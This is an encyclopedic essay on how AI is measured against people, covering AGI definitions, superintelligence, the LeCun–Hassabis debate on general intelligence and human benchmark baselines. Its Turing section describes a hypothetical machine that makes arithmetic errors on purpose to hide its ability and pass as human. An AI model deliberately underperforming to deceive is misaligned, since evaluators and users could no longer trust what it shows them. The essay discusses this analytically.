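# The human brain as a benchmark for machine intelligence, and what lies beyond it

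## What "human-level" and "beyond human" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people do with their minds, such as holding a conversation, translating a letter, playing chess or proving a theorem. Since the field began in the 1950s, researchers have judged their machines mainly by comparing them with people. The threshold that matters most came to be called "human-level", a term now used in forecasts, research agendas and arguments over regulation. "Superintelligence" usually means intelligence well beyond that threshold. Both terms imply a scale with a human point on it. The position of that point depends on choices that speakers rarely spell out, because people differ enormously from one another and the same person does far better with a library and a computer than without.

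### From Turing's game to AGI

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the comparison famous. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a party game. In the imitation game, an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator get it right. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. In the later version, commonly known as the Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to pick out the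 person. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 passed decisively in 2025, and the news drew little attention, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

Passing for a person is an odd goal for a machine, because a machine that far outdoes people at something has to hide it. In one of Turing's sample questions, the imagined player is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, takes about thirty seconds, and gives 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. He also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that nobody need worry about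 it if a machine can play the game well. Success may be good evidence of thought, but failure is very weak evidence against it, since a machine can fail by being too good. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* concluded that passing the test was not a sensible goal for the field.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, proposed testing machines on work instead of conversation. Programs pass his employment test when they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress (passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*). The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper. The abstract of his 2005 article calls for systems that can learn any of thousands of jobs by being educable, as people are. Nilsson did not want a separate special-purpose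 program for each job. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues adopted the abstract's proposal as a practical goal for their own research.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, recommended the test in *What is AGI?* (2013) but doubted that any single human could pass it. MIRI imagined a vocational exam for each job on a long list. Many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of the exams, but only if they had a whole lifetime to train for each. Nilsson called this standard "human-level", but it describes the combined abilities of a workforce.

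Most of the argument now runs under another name, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 in an article on military technology, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it in the following decade for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, went through nine definitions of AGI and related ideas, and noted that this one leaves open which tasks and which people. OpenAI's charter stays close to Nilsson, with "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, picked a person instead. Their AGI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten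 abilities, from general knowledge to reaction speed, and each ability counts for a tenth of the score. They rule out the pooled knowledge and skills of all well-educated adults, and they separate their "human-level" AI from "economy-level" AI, which would have the specialized know-how that employers pay for. (*AI Must Embrace Specialization*, as its short title runs, or in full *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), denies that human cognition is general in the first place.)

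The choice of definition has mattered financially. The agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems generate more than $100 billion in profit, a definition that doesn't refer to human ability. Under the revised agreement of October 2025, an expert panel must verify any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Scientific American asked at the time how the panel would decide.

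### Human-like and human-level

Two phrases that sound interchangeable cause a good deal of the muddle. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, separate them cleanly. A human-like system thinks by processes comparable to those of people. A human-level system thinks as well as people do, by whatever means. Neither property implies the other. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any accountant and does it in a way that no accountant does. A program that faithfully modeled human memory, forgetting included, could be very human-like and quite bad at exams. (The Turing test tracks neither property. What counts there is whether the answers look human.)

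Morris and colleagues want to define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it, for two practical reasons. Today's language models succeed without learning as people do, and scientists have no agreed way to detect inner properties such as consciousness. Subasioglu and Subasioglu disagree. Their better argument is that a test score reflects both what a system can work out and what it happened to see in training. A system may fail because it never saw the material, or pass because it saw the exact question. Davis, writing for the OECD, raises a related worry that exams designed for people are built on the assumption that whoever takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A machine that passes the bar exam, for example, may be unable to read a clock.

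These objections seriously weaken the inference from "it scored as well as people" to "it is as intelligent as people". They do less to weaken the simpler claim that a machine performs a certain task as well as certain people do. That claim is about the level of performance, and the machine's internal processes matter to it mostly because they help predict how the machine will do on a different task.

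### One theorem, five comparisons

According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Aguilera Briones tested one strong claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on graded levels, a psychological profile, or how efficiently a system learns new skills, and the evidence was inconclusive under the economic definition. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement, but the disagreement is easy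 to reproduce with a single task.

Suppose a machine takes a conjecture in number theory and returns a correct proof within a day. Is that human-level?

A machine that proves a theorem in number theory outperforms the median adult, but so would a far weaker machine, because most adults have never written a proof. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, they would count only people who are literate and fluent in it. A system is "Competent" at a task if it reaches the 50th percentile of that group and "Expert" if it reaches the 90th. This is a sensible fix, but the result still depends on who is counted as having the skill. A good doctoral student may well be at the 90th percentile if the group includes every student who ever passed a course in proofs, while the machine's proof might rank near the middle if the group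 includes only working number theorists.

An expert in the relevant area of number theory might have found the same proof in a month. The machine would then have matched her result in less time, and whether that is "human-level" or "superhuman" depends on whether speed counts. Comparing the machine with the best living person raises a different problem, because the best person for this theorem is probably not the best person for the next one. "The best human" across all of mathematics is a composite of many people. No single mathematician performs at that level, so a machine could fall well short of it and still be better than every individual alive at most of the subject.

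*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) lists access to tools, along with education and culture, among the differences that leave "the level of a human" without a well-defined reference point. A number theorist would do much worse without paper, and the professional people usually have in mind also has a library and algebra software. If she can also use the theorem-proving machine she is being compared with, the comparison mostly breaks down, because she can always submit the machine's proof. The test then measures how much she adds to it.

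The last candidate is the whole research community. If hundreds of specialists had tried and failed for forty years to prove the conjecture, a correct proof by the machine would be a strong result, but only about one problem. It would not make the machine equal to the community, which also came up with the conjecture, developed the concepts needed to state it, judged it worth forty years of work, and wrote most of the literature the machine learned from. A machine could be much better than mathematicians at solving problems while still being worse at posing good ones.

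### Past the human range

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the term its standard definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however strong it is. Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence.

- **Speed superintelligence** does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom imagines a software copy of a brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic works out: five hours at that rate come to 50,000 hours of thought, or nearly six years.
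- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many lesser minds, joined so well that the whole far outperforms any existing mind or organization across many general fields. Companies and scientific communities are modest versions of the same idea. The arrangement suits problems that come apart into pieces, and suits less well a problem for which one head has to hold everything at once.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. This is the hardest form to pin down. Comparisons with animals help a little: a thousand chimpanzees, or one chimpanzee at a thousand times the speed, would presumably still not get as far as algebra.

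The earlier theorem could come from any of the three forms. A fast mind gets through six years of ordinary attempts within a day, a collective tries a thousand approaches at once, and a mind of higher quality finds an approach that would not have occurred to a person. All three might produce the same proof, which makes it hard to infer the form of an intellect from its results alone. Bostrom thought the difference might matter less in the long run, since a superintelligence of any one form could in time develop the technology to build the others.

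The term "superintelligence" is mostly applied to machines. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) discusses people changed by technology. It defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any present human could attain without new technology. Bostrom lists three general capacities: healthspan (staying healthy and active), cognition and emotion. Since one is enough, a person of ordinary intelligence who stayed healthy for several centuries would be posthuman but not superintelligent.

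This definition is fairly careful about its comparison group, compared with "human-level". It sets the bar at the most that any living person could achieve with effort, rather than at what people typically achieve. In the essay's imagined transformation, the early gains in memory and concentration don't count because they stay within the natural human range. The posthuman stage comes later, around a 170th birthday, with friends who share thoughts that unaugmented people could not think. The definition also settles how to treat tools, at least for a while. Whatever a person can do with existing technology counts as human, and only new technology can take anyone past that limit. But the definition dates from 2008, and the limit shifts as new technology becomes existing technology.

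### Where machines stand in December 2026

AI's abilities are now very uneven compared with people's. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a set of ordinary computer tasks. That order of strengths would be very strange in a person. In the same month OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had long defeated mathematicians. OpenAI says a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra then put it into a form a computer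 could check. Yet machines remain far worse than people at learning from small amounts of data. A child becomes fluent on a tiny fraction of the text that a language model takes in. Goertzel, who has worked with Astra, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that it did nothing he could not do on his own, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. In Bostrom's terms, Goertzel was describing speed without quality, though he is only one user discussing one model.

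A single system can be far above people at some tasks and far below them at others, so it is unclear whether the human level is a sound measure or only seems like one because people are doing the measuring. It is also unclear whether the human mind limits what anyone can understand. Bostrom, in *Transhumanist Values*, supposes that humans can think only a tiny part of the thoughts that are possible, and that we may be as poorly equipped to understand an enhanced mind as chimpanzees are to understand us. The analogy is natural but may fail where it matters, because chimpanzees do not have writing, mathematics or computers. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and he is probably right that nothing in nature marks it as the top, but how much room there is above it remains an open question.

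## Whether human intelligence is general

Most definitions of AGI treat people as the model of a general mind. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks that human intelligence is specialized and that people mistake it for general intelligence. He has long held this view. *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) reports a lecture at Columbia University in which he called humans "highly specialized" and said that he hated the term AGI. The view led to a public dispute in December 2025, after LeCun said on The Information Bottleneck podcast (*EP20*, 2025) that there was no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

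The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both LeCun and Hassabis. LeCun's central claim is that the feeling of being general is an illusion, because people can list only the problems they can imagine, so any such list will make them look versatile. Hassabis answered that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in every environment a computer could simulate. In Hassabis's sense, a general system only has to be able to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains qualify because they are approximate Turing machines (idealized computers with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape to write on). Elon Musk sided with Hassabis, and the physicist David Deutsch holds a still stronger view, that people can explain anything that can be explained.

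The two men agree more than their tone suggests. Hassabis granted that any practical, finite system must specialize to some degree in whatever it is learning. They disagree about whether an ability that needs unlimited time and memory should be called "general".

### The chess argument

In February 2026 LeCun published a fuller version of his case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, written with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They consider two reasons for calling people general. One is that an educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, walking and abstract thinking. The other is that people as a species can train for almost any specialty, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They call both reasons circular, because the tasks that count as evidence of generality come from what people do.

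The main example LeCun and his co-authors give is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. They conclude that he is good only by human standards, since programs that play far better are not particularly hard to write. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun observes that a $30 gadget can beat people at chess. He says this is because chess rewards a fast search through an enormous tree of possible moves, and people have too little speed and memory for it. Walking is easy for people but hard for machines. Researchers call this reversal Moravec's paradox, and LeCun and his co-authors take it as a sign that evolution tuned people for survival in the physical world.

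Carlsen's losses to machines are a good reason not to treat the best human as the top of the scale, but they are weak evidence that people are narrow. Chess results measure how well people do at one task, while generality concerns how many tasks they can do or learn. A creature that was mediocre at ten thousand things would be very general even if it never won a tournament. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used chess to illustrate human adaptability. If someone changed the rules, they wrote, the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless until its engineers intervened. Hassabis added that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

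LeCun has a better example, from an older interview with Lex Fridman, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. The optic nerve has about a million fibers. Suppose that a device in front of the eyes rearranges the incoming pixels according to a random pattern that never changes. All the information still arrives, but LeCun thinks that the wearer's visual cortex could never make sense of it. Two points that are neighbors in the world would reach distant parts of the cortex, where the neurons have no connections to each other. (People do adjust to goggles that turn the view upside down, but those keep neighbors together.)

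The scrambled world isn't very complicated, since a complete list of where each pixel goes takes about 18.5 million bits, a little over two megabytes. A program could probably reconstruct the list from enough footage, because neighboring points tend to have similar brightness. LeCun's argument requires a task like this, with plenty of structure that a machine could learn but an unaided brain very likely couldn't. The example also counts against his claim that people cannot perceive their blind spots, since he found this one by thinking about it, and an engineer could write software to undo the scrambling.

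### Counting what a brain could learn

In the same interview LeCun offered what he called a quasi-mathematical argument. It can be illustrated with a lamp, *n* switches, and a rule that decides, for every setting of the switches, whether the lamp is on. Two switches have four settings, and the lamp can be on or off for each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. In general, *n* switches have 2^n settings and 2^(2^n) possible rules. Five switches already allow more than four billion rules.

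Fifty switches have 2^50 possible settings, or about 10^15. A rule can be stored by writing down one bit for each setting, and most rules can't be stored in much less space because there are too few short descriptions for them all. Fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. A typical rule for 50 switches therefore takes about 10^15 bits, roughly a common estimate of a human brain's storage capacity. Even a black-and-white picture seven pixels wide and seven high has 49 inputs. For LeCun's million nerve fibers, the number of settings has about 300,000 digits. He concluded that the visual cortex can compute only a "tiny sliver" of the possible functions.

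He is right, but the same count applies to every finite system. A machine with a million times the brain's storage would fill it by memorizing a typical rule for 70 switches instead of 50. If this limit makes people specialists, it makes every possible machine a specialist too, so the word doesn't describe anything particular to people.

The more important reply is that hardly anyone would want to learn a typical rule, which is a list of 10^15 coin tosses with no pattern. The rule "the lamp is on when more than half the switches are on" also covers every setting, in one sentence that a child can learn. Grammar, the laws of motion and the rules of chess can be compressed in the same way. LeCun accepts the premise, since he told Manyika that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity, except for a tiny number of things that are simple by that measure. The functions worth learning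 are mostly in that tiny compressible part, and counting all functions doesn't show how much of it people can learn.

A compressible rule is not necessarily learnable. The program for a good cipher is short, yet nobody is supposed to be able to work out the rule from examples of its output. So some structured tasks may be too hard for both people and machines to learn, while others, such as the scrambled pixels, may be too hard only for the unaided brain.

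### No free lunch

LeCun also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s. Roughly, if every possible problem counts equally, all learning methods do equally well on cases they have not seen.

Averaged over all possible rules, a learner that extends the patterns it has seen does no better on cases it has not seen than one that always bets against those patterns. Suppose that a lamp has two switches, and that it is off when both are off and on when either one alone is on. Of the 16 possible rules, two fit these observations, and they differ only in whether the lamp is on when both switches are on. If the two rules are equally likely, no method of guessing that case can be right more than half the time. The same holds for any number of switches.

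But anyone who has lived in a house with a staircase will guess "off". Electricians wire stairwell lamps so that either switch changes the state of the light, so one of the two remaining rules is much more likely than the other. The theorem depends on counting all rules equally, but some occur more often than others. For example, objects persist, and nearby points tend to look alike. A learner that relies on such regularities will outperform one that doesn't on a wide range of real tasks.

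Goldfeder and colleagues reasonably infer from the theorem that no feasible system can be general over everything computable. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This argument works only if every task needs its own share. A person who learns arithmetic can use it in carpentry, navigation and bookkeeping without relearning it for each. Goldfeder and colleagues note that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure and can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. How much real tasks have in common is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

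### A score over every environment

If problems should not count equally, someone has to choose the weights. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Marcus Hutter did so with a formula. They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The parts are less forbidding than they look.

- **π** is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
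- **μ** is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the coins, and wins a dollar if it guessed right.
- **E** is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V** is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
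- **K(μ)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight. Each extra bit of description halves it, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

The sum adds up the weighted rewards over all the environments. Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20. An agent that earns only a tenth of the possible reward in the simpler one adds about a hundred times as much to its score as it would by performing perfectly in the other. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does very well in one fairly complicated environment and very badly in thousands of simpler ones. The patternless rules for 50 switches, at around 10^15 bits each, count for practically nothing. Legg and Hutter point out that the no free lunch theorem does not apply to their measure, because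 they don't weight environments equally.

Nobody can compute the score. A researcher can find a short program that describes an environment, but proving that its length is K would mean ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. The sum also has infinitely many terms. AIXI, the ideal agent that would achieve the maximum score, is uncomputable for the same reason. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a finite sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) still described the original measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

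A subtler problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that can change which of two agents ranks higher. In a language with a one-word command for "human face", recognizing faces would count as a simple task, which would raise people's scores. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple languages, but they had no elegant way to remove it. So even this measure, which they designed to be free of human bias, requires first deciding what counts as simple.

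Their remarks on people are surprisingly close to LeCun's. Much of the brain exists to process signals from the human senses, they wrote, "and thus is quite specialised". They wondered whether a person would score that highly compared with some learning algorithms, and said it was hard to know without experiments. Hassabis could accept all of this, because it concerns universal intelligence, which he doesn't claim people have. But the formula can't settle what he does claim, because it puts no limit on the agent's computing resources. A gigantic table of ready-made answers would score as well as a compact mind that behaved in the same way. A measure that could settle a dispute over what finite brains can do would have to limit those resources.

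### General over which tasks?

In *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), Angshul Majumdar argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, a distribution of how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and limits on computing, memory, samples, time and tools. An agent must then meet nine conditions. One is breadth, which requires it to reach a fixed score on all but a small fraction of the tasks drawn from the distribution. The others include learning quickly within a task, carrying over what it has learned, and judging its own chances of success accurately.

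Majumdar proves that the same agent can pass under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. The proof uses two distributions, one containing only a task the agent does well and the other only a task it does badly, and sets the pass mark between the two scores. The result is correct but trivial, like the fact that any student would pass an exam made up of questions she can answer. It doesn't show whether the verdict would change between two distributions that anyone would seriously propose.

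Another of his theorems shows that a change in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from meeting the condition for breadth. Suppose the definition lets an agent fail on 5 percent of tasks. If a task that the agent always fails replaces 6 percent of the mix, the agent no longer meets the condition. Majumdar describes such shifts as arbitrarily small, but the proof needs a shift larger than the permitted failure rate, so in this example it covers a shift of 6 percent but not 1 percent. He also shows that requiring a good average under every possible distribution amounts to judging the agent by its worst task. People do terribly by that standard, since most of them can't multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads.

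The theorems are modest, but specifying tasks and resources as they do helps clarify the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis. LeCun considers all computable tasks given a brain's actual resources, and by that standard people are certainly not general. Hassabis considers the same tasks with unlimited resources. These are different claims, so both can be right.

A more useful question, between these two, is how well people can learn the tasks that might turn up in a world like this one, including tasks nobody has met yet, given a lifetime to learn and other people's writings to learn from. Here the historical record favors Hassabis. People have built the Boeing 747, one of his examples, and developed calculus, though hunter-gatherers needed neither. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Either that range is wide enough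 to include aircraft and calculus, in which case calling it narrow is misleading, or people have gone well beyond it. We can't tell from the record how many equally learnable tasks people have missed, so LeCun's worry about blind spots still has some force.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop AGI as a goal. They sort existing definitions along two axes. The first is whether a system can *do* tasks or can *learn* to do them. The second is scope, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The sorting is useful because it separates Nilsson's employment test, which belongs at the doing end, from his call for educable systems, which belongs at the learning end, even though both go by the name "human-level". Goldfeder and colleagues also mention a possible third axis, from observable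 ability to inner experience, but set it aside because no test could settle where a system falls on it.

They then require a definition to be feasible with finite resources, internally consistent (a definition presented as general must actually be general), and assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. Every definition in their table fails. Legg and Hutter's is infeasible, they say, because no finite system could be strong in all computable environments. This is a little unfair, because the measure gives every agent a score and doesn't require strength everywhere. They call the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because it takes a well-educated adult as its model. OpenAI's wording about economically valuable work appears twice, under different names, and fails once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess.

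They propose replacing AGI with **superhuman adaptable intelligence** (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills.

SAI does best on consistency, since it makes no claim to be general. Its feasibility is less clear. Its proponents distinguish learning a task from already being able to do it, and a system that learns on demand does avoid having to store every skill in advance. But the no free lunch theorem is about learning itself, so this distinction does not avoid the problem. If SAI is possible, it is because it is restricted to tasks that people can do or would find useful, which is the same kind of restriction its proponents criticize in other definitions.

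Adaptability is hard to measure under the proposed definition. If one system learns a new laboratory technique in an hour and a new language in a month, while another does the reverse, which is more adaptable depends on how much each task counts, and the definition gives no weights. It also doesn't specify whether "speed" means hours, examples or computing power. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't define utility precisely. It mentions economic value and societal agreement as candidates, and calls the choice "largely orthogonal" to its argument. That may be true of the claim that people are specialized, but the choice is central to measuring progress, because changing the list of important tasks can reverse the ranking. The paper also objects that OpenAI's definition would require testing against an ever-growing set of tasks, but its own "any task humans can do" has the same problem unless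 someone picks a sample.

People will pick the sample, at least for now. SAI removes human performance as the upper limit, which is an improvement, but people still decide which tasks matter. A useful task that nobody has thought of can't appear on the test, and by LeCun's own argument about blind spots, there may be very many such tasks.

### What Turing completeness buys

Hassabis's strongest argument appeals to the Turing machine. A system is Turing complete if someone can program it to carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Strictly speaking, a brain doesn't qualify, because its memory is finite and a Turing machine's tape is unlimited. A person with pencil and paper comes much closer, because she can follow any list of exact instructions one step at a time and keep notes for as long as she has time and paper. Goldfeder and colleagues call it "far from an obvious fact" that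 brains are even approximately Turing complete, but a person with writing materials seems to lack only unlimited time and paper.

A patient person with enough paper could in principle carry out any computation a machine can. If a superintelligence is a computer program, a human clerk could work through it by hand. That weakens Bostrom's chimpanzee analogy, because as far as anyone knows a chimpanzee can't learn to follow an arbitrary list of written instructions.

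Turing completeness is also a very low bar. A home computer from the 1980s would meet it with enough added memory, and nobody thinks that such a machine has general intelligence. It learns nothing unless someone supplies a learning program. Hassabis moves from what a system can compute to what it can *learn*, but Turing completeness covers only what it can compute. It guarantees that some program for the task would run on the system. Finding that program from experience takes data and the right expectations about the world, as in the example of the two-switch lamp.

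Time also limits what a person can learn. To learn a patternless rule for 50 switches, she would have to see essentially every setting. At one setting per second, this would take about 36 million years, so she would die long before her memory filled up. Highly structured tasks can be out of reach too. Suppose a chess program examines ten million positions before it moves. A clerk working through the same positions by hand, at one a minute without sleeping, would need 19 years to produce a single move. Her move would be as good as the program's, but she might still not understand why it was good.

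## Tests that use people as the yardstick

Researchers can compare people and machines by giving both the same tasks, without first settling whether either is generally intelligent. Most claims that a system has reached human level come from such comparisons. Each comparison needs a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on a test that the machine also takes. The choice of people, time limit, tools and pay changes this score, sometimes by more than the gap between the people and the machine.

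### How a baseline is made

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has one of the better documented sets of human baselines. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, hires people and times them on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It uses those times to work out a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

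METR's contractors are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top hundred universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the machines, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. But METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, as would people who already knew the code. The contractors start each task without knowing the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and it might take someone who had worked on the project for a year far less.

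METR averages the times its contractors take to complete a task using the geometric mean. If one contractor takes an hour and another takes four, the ordinary average is two and a half hours, but the geometric mean (the square root of one times four) is two. METR estimates that the ordinary average would make its tasks look about 25 percent longer.

METR also leaves out failed attempts, because its contractors often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But a person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task takes that person more than six hours, and leaving out the attempt discards this information. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) put the failures back in, and the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent.

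Pay matters most on long tasks, where people are tempted to quit. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR plays down its data on how often people succeed because its participants had too little incentive to finish the long tasks. The resulting error could be large. According to a comment under the post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, if well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would stop keeping up with people at a task length of 35.9 minutes.

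These choices have little effect on the trend. If every human time is 30 percent too short, every model's horizon is too short by the same proportion, and the rate of growth stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, though stronger contractors on the harder tasks could still bias it. The choices do matter for claims that a model is "human-level", because those claims depend on how long the horizon is.

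### People who disagree with the answer key

Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI) have an answer key but no human baseline. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave such tests to people. They drew 30 random questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, dark humor, moral permissibility and other people's beliefs. They recruited 117 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The participants rated each possible answer on a slider from 0 to 100 and reported their confidence on a second slider. This produced 2,685 trials, or about ten per question.

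On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7 percent of the time. Agreement was highest, at 88 percent, on simple ethical questions. On a test that asks whether a remark is supportive, it was 45 percent, which is worse than flipping a coin. The official answer for one remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," was unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69.4 out of 100 for supportiveness.

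A model that always agreed with the key would score 100 percent on these questions and beat the people by thirty points. This would only show that the model had learned the opinions of whoever wrote the key, though someone could report it as superhuman social understanding. The gap is also hard to blame on careless participants, since many rated themselves quite sure of answers in the middle of the scale. Ying and colleagues want benchmarks to keep the whole spread of human answers and to test whether a model reproduces it, including people's uncertainty.

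They chose tests on subjective matters, so the 69.7 percent figure is weak evidence about benchmarks in mathematics or programming, where an answer key can be objectively correct. Their recommendations are meant for tests of whether a system is human-like, which they define by its pattern of answers and errors, not by its inner workings. But many claims about human-level performance have relied on answer keys to subjective tests like these.

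In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist from the literature on measurement and applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims that models outperform people. A small sample, for example, can make such a claim unreliable. Suppose that ten people average 70 percent on a test and their scores typically differ from that average by 15 points. The average for the population they come from could easily be anywhere between about 59 and 81 percent. A model that scores 78 percent would beat the average of those ten people but might not beat the average of the population.

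Part of the remedy is better reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

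### Scoring a whole mind

A baseline on one task supports a claim about that task, but Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition of AGI takes a well-educated adult as its model, tried to cover the whole mind. They started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results by looking for groups of scores that rise and fall together from person to person. The theory is a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

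Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests for these narrow abilities and checked whether AI systems could pass them. The table shows each system's score out of ten on each broad ability. A total of 100 would count as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
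| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is well over a year old, so its score of 57 doesn't represent current systems. The most interesting result is its zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. A person who scored zero on this would need constant care, even if they were good at mathematics.

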